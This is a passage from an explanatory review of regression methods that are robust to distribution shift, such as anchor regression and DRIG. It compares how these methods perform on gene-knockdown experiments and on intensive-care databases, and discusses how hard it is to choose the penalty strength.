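Even ordinary least squares improves a lot when the training data are more varied. Adding all ten knockdowns lowers its largest error by 26%, and replacing it with DRIG then lowers the error by another 16%. The reweighting penalty lowers the error by a third with untreated cells alone, but adding more environments hardly helps it further. It is the best single method when there are few knockdowns, and DRIG is better when there are more. Combining DRIG with the reweighting penalty gives the lowest error in every row where both are available.

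All these numbers overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because Yang and colleagues gave each method the penalty strength that worked best on the test environments, which an analyst could not do. Tuning this way also makes it almost impossible for DRIG or anchor regression to do worse than least squares, since both become pooled least squares at $\gamma = 1$ and the tuning can choose a value near that whenever a larger penalty does harm. With no knockdowns, the best strength for the reweighting penalty was the largest one tried in all 20 selections. This is good evidence that a strong penalty would have helped, but not that anyone could have known this from the untreated cells.

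Kostin and colleagues used the same data source to study knockdowns absent from the training data. They predicted each of 28 genes from three covariates, the genes most correlated with it. Each training set contained untreated cells and cells with one of the three covariates knocked down. The test sets combined cells that had this same knockdown with cells in which one of the other two covariates was knocked down.

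Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test set contained only the familiar knockdown, but both did worse than least squares when it included any share of the unfamiliar one. The predictor that Kostin and colleagues designed for unseen directions did better, and its lead over anchor regression and DRIG widened as the unfamiliar share grew. Its error also stayed fairly stable when they tested on cells further from the untreated average, while the errors of the older invariance-based methods clearly rose. Each comparison averages over 28 genes and three training sets, so it doesn't show how a method does on its worst gene.

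This seems to conflict with the first experiment, where *every* test knockdown was new and DRIG still beat least squares. But probably only the direction in which the measured variables move has to be familiar, and knocking down a new gene can move them in a familiar direction. Shen and colleagues trained on knockdowns of all ten measured genes, including the outcome. An eleventh gene can affect a linear prediction only by moving some combination of those ten, and the training data already contain shifts in each of them. When the training data contain a knockdown of only one of three covariates, most directions are new. The table also fits this explanation, since DRIG improves on least squares by 0.12 with one knockdown and by 0.26 with three.

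Nobody knows the causal parents of these genes, so none of the three papers could include a predictor known to use exactly those parents. The four conditions for its optimality probably fail too, because thousands of unmeasured genes may affect both the covariates and the outcome, and knocking down one of them may affect the outcome directly. The experiments are therefore better tests of the methods for bounded shifts, which allow for both problems, than of the original theorem.

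### Hospitals

Intensive-care units differ in their equipment, patients and treatment habits. Some relations in the data should hold across units. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere. But doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, so the drugs are also associated with a higher risk of death, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's policy.

Shen and colleagues predicted patients' average heart rate on the third day after admission from 31 measurements. They trained on 784 observations from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital that was not in the training data. DRIG predicted better than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled least squares, even though DRIG's main guarantee requires one region to have the weakest noise in every direction and none did. But one small sample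 from one hospital is little evidence about the worst case over hospitals.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. One task is to predict, 24 hours ahead, the blood level of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. The others are to predict lactate levels, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. The study uses linear anchor regression and introduces anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a large collection of small decision trees. The anchor variable is the database a patient's record comes from.

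Six of the databases are fairly similar. Londschien and colleagues tested on each of these after training on the other five. They used three unusual databases only for testing: one from a Chicago-area hospital group with sparser records, one of patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital, and one from a Chinese children's hospital.

For creatinine, anchor boosting with a well-chosen $\gamma$ had a mean squared error about 1% lower than the same model without the anchor penalty on four of the nine databases, and about 3% lower on the children's hospital database. By the same comparison, linear anchor regression lowered the error by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital, and by less on two others. On the remaining databases, the penalty made little difference or did not help.

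A gain of 1% to 3% can understate the improvement, because the total error may include a lot of error that no predictor can remove. In the river example, suppose the gauge's offset has a mean square of 2. The minimax predictor then has risk 0.75, while the parent predictor and the half-and-half predictor both have risk 1, so the gain is 25%. If the recorded river levels also contain errors with variance 20, the risks become 20.75 and 21, and the same reduction of 0.25 is a gain of only 1.2%.

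Londschien and colleagues therefore measure the value of an imported model by how many of a hospital's own patients would be needed to train a local model that predicts as well. The anchor penalty roughly doubled this number for one database with boosting and for three with linear regression. It tended to help most where few local patients were enough to match the imported model, that is, where the new hospital was most unlike the old ones, and this agrees with the theory.

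The same scale also shows the limits of a better penalty. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match models trained on about 300,000 patients from six databases. In general, it is best to use the imported model as it is when there are very few local patients, to refit it to the local data when there are more, and to train a new model on local data alone when there are many.

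Shen and colleagues saw something similar in the gene data. Given a fairly small number of test cells with known outcomes, both adaptive versions of DRIG were more accurate than every method that used only the training data. The more flexible version was also more accurate than least squares fitted to those test cells alone, but its advantage shrank as the number of test cells grew.

Outside intensive care, Liu and colleagues had earlier tested their search for the best stable predictor on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Londschien illustrates CVaR anchor regression, a method meant for rare, large shifts, on New York taxi data.

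### Choosing the penalty

In theory, $\gamma$ is how much larger the second moment of future shifts may be than that of past ones. The hospital data show that it is hard to choose in practice. The obvious method is to leave out each training database in turn and find the $\gamma$ that gives the best predictions for it. This usually gave values between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. The method can choose too small a value because leaving out one of several similar hospitals doesn't simulate an unusual one.

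Choosing $\gamma$ by the error on the worst database instead of the average error doesn't solve the problem. Error varied far more between databases than it did with the penalty, so the worst database may just be the noisiest one.

The alternative is to choose $\gamma$ by guessing from prior knowledge how large future shifts will be. But the best $\gamma$ for linear anchor regression also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small. When that penalty was ten times as strong, the best $\gamma$ was about a tenth as large. Londschien and colleagues know of no theory that explains this. One reason to expect some trade-off is that both penalties reduce the weight on unstable covariates, so increasing one reduces the need for the other.

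The method assumes that an anchor variable does not depend on the patient's condition during the hospital stay. Diagnosis codes violate this assumption because hospitals typically assign them at the end of a stay. Using them as anchors still improved predictions of lactate on several databases, although the theory gives no guarantee for such anchors.

### How well do the results fit the theory?

Regression on all covariates should predict better than other methods when shifts are mild and worse when they are strong enough. The light tunnel experiments give the clearest evidence that it does worse under strong shifts, because the researchers controlled the interventions and could strengthen them step by step. The hospital data support both predictions more weakly, since the anchor penalty helped most at unfamiliar hospitals and did little at some of the others. The gene experiments show that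 the size of a shift is not enough to predict which method does best, because a method that protects against large shifts in familiar directions can do worse than no protection when the shift is in a new direction.

Intermediate predictors should do best when shifts are limited, and too strong a penalty should reduce accuracy. Both effects appear in the hospital data. In the gene data, raising $\gamma$ beyond 5 changed the largest error very little. This is consistent with the theory, because the 50 test environments were chosen for their large shifts and the predictor changes slowly at large $\gamma$, as in the river example. With milder test shifts, a large $\gamma$ would probably do worse relative to smaller values.

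The reduction in squared error ranges from 1% in hospitals to a third in the most favourable gene comparison. The larger reductions come from test environments that were chosen because least squares failed there, with penalties tuned on those same environments. The hospital test environments were not chosen this way, but the penalties were still tuned on them to some extent.

Making predictions more stable can reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. Kühne and colleagues cite a study by Brevoort and colleagues that examined the effect of ignoring authorized-user accounts in the credit scores discussed earlier. Overall accuracy did not change detectably, but it dropped significantly for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. Although others can manipulate authorized-user accounts, they are one of the few sources of information about these applicants.

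The claim about causal parents has had the least direct testing. The light tunnel is the only one of these recent experiments in which the researchers knew which recorded variables were causes and tried a predictor that used only those. That predictor was stable but not the most accurate. The people who proposed the methods ran all of these tests. An outside comparison by Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, found no advantage for causal features on tabular benchmarks.

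Such benchmarks may violate all four conditions. Take a task that predicts people's incomes in one state from data on another. The states may differ in how income depends on education, which is an intervention on the outcome. Unrecorded family background may affect both education and income. Researchers have to pick the causal features by judgement, so they may miss some parents or include variables that are not parents. And the effects of income may not have changed in any way that makes them misleading, in which case they are as useful in the new state as in the old one. When shifts are this mild, the theory predicts that the regression on all covariates will do better.
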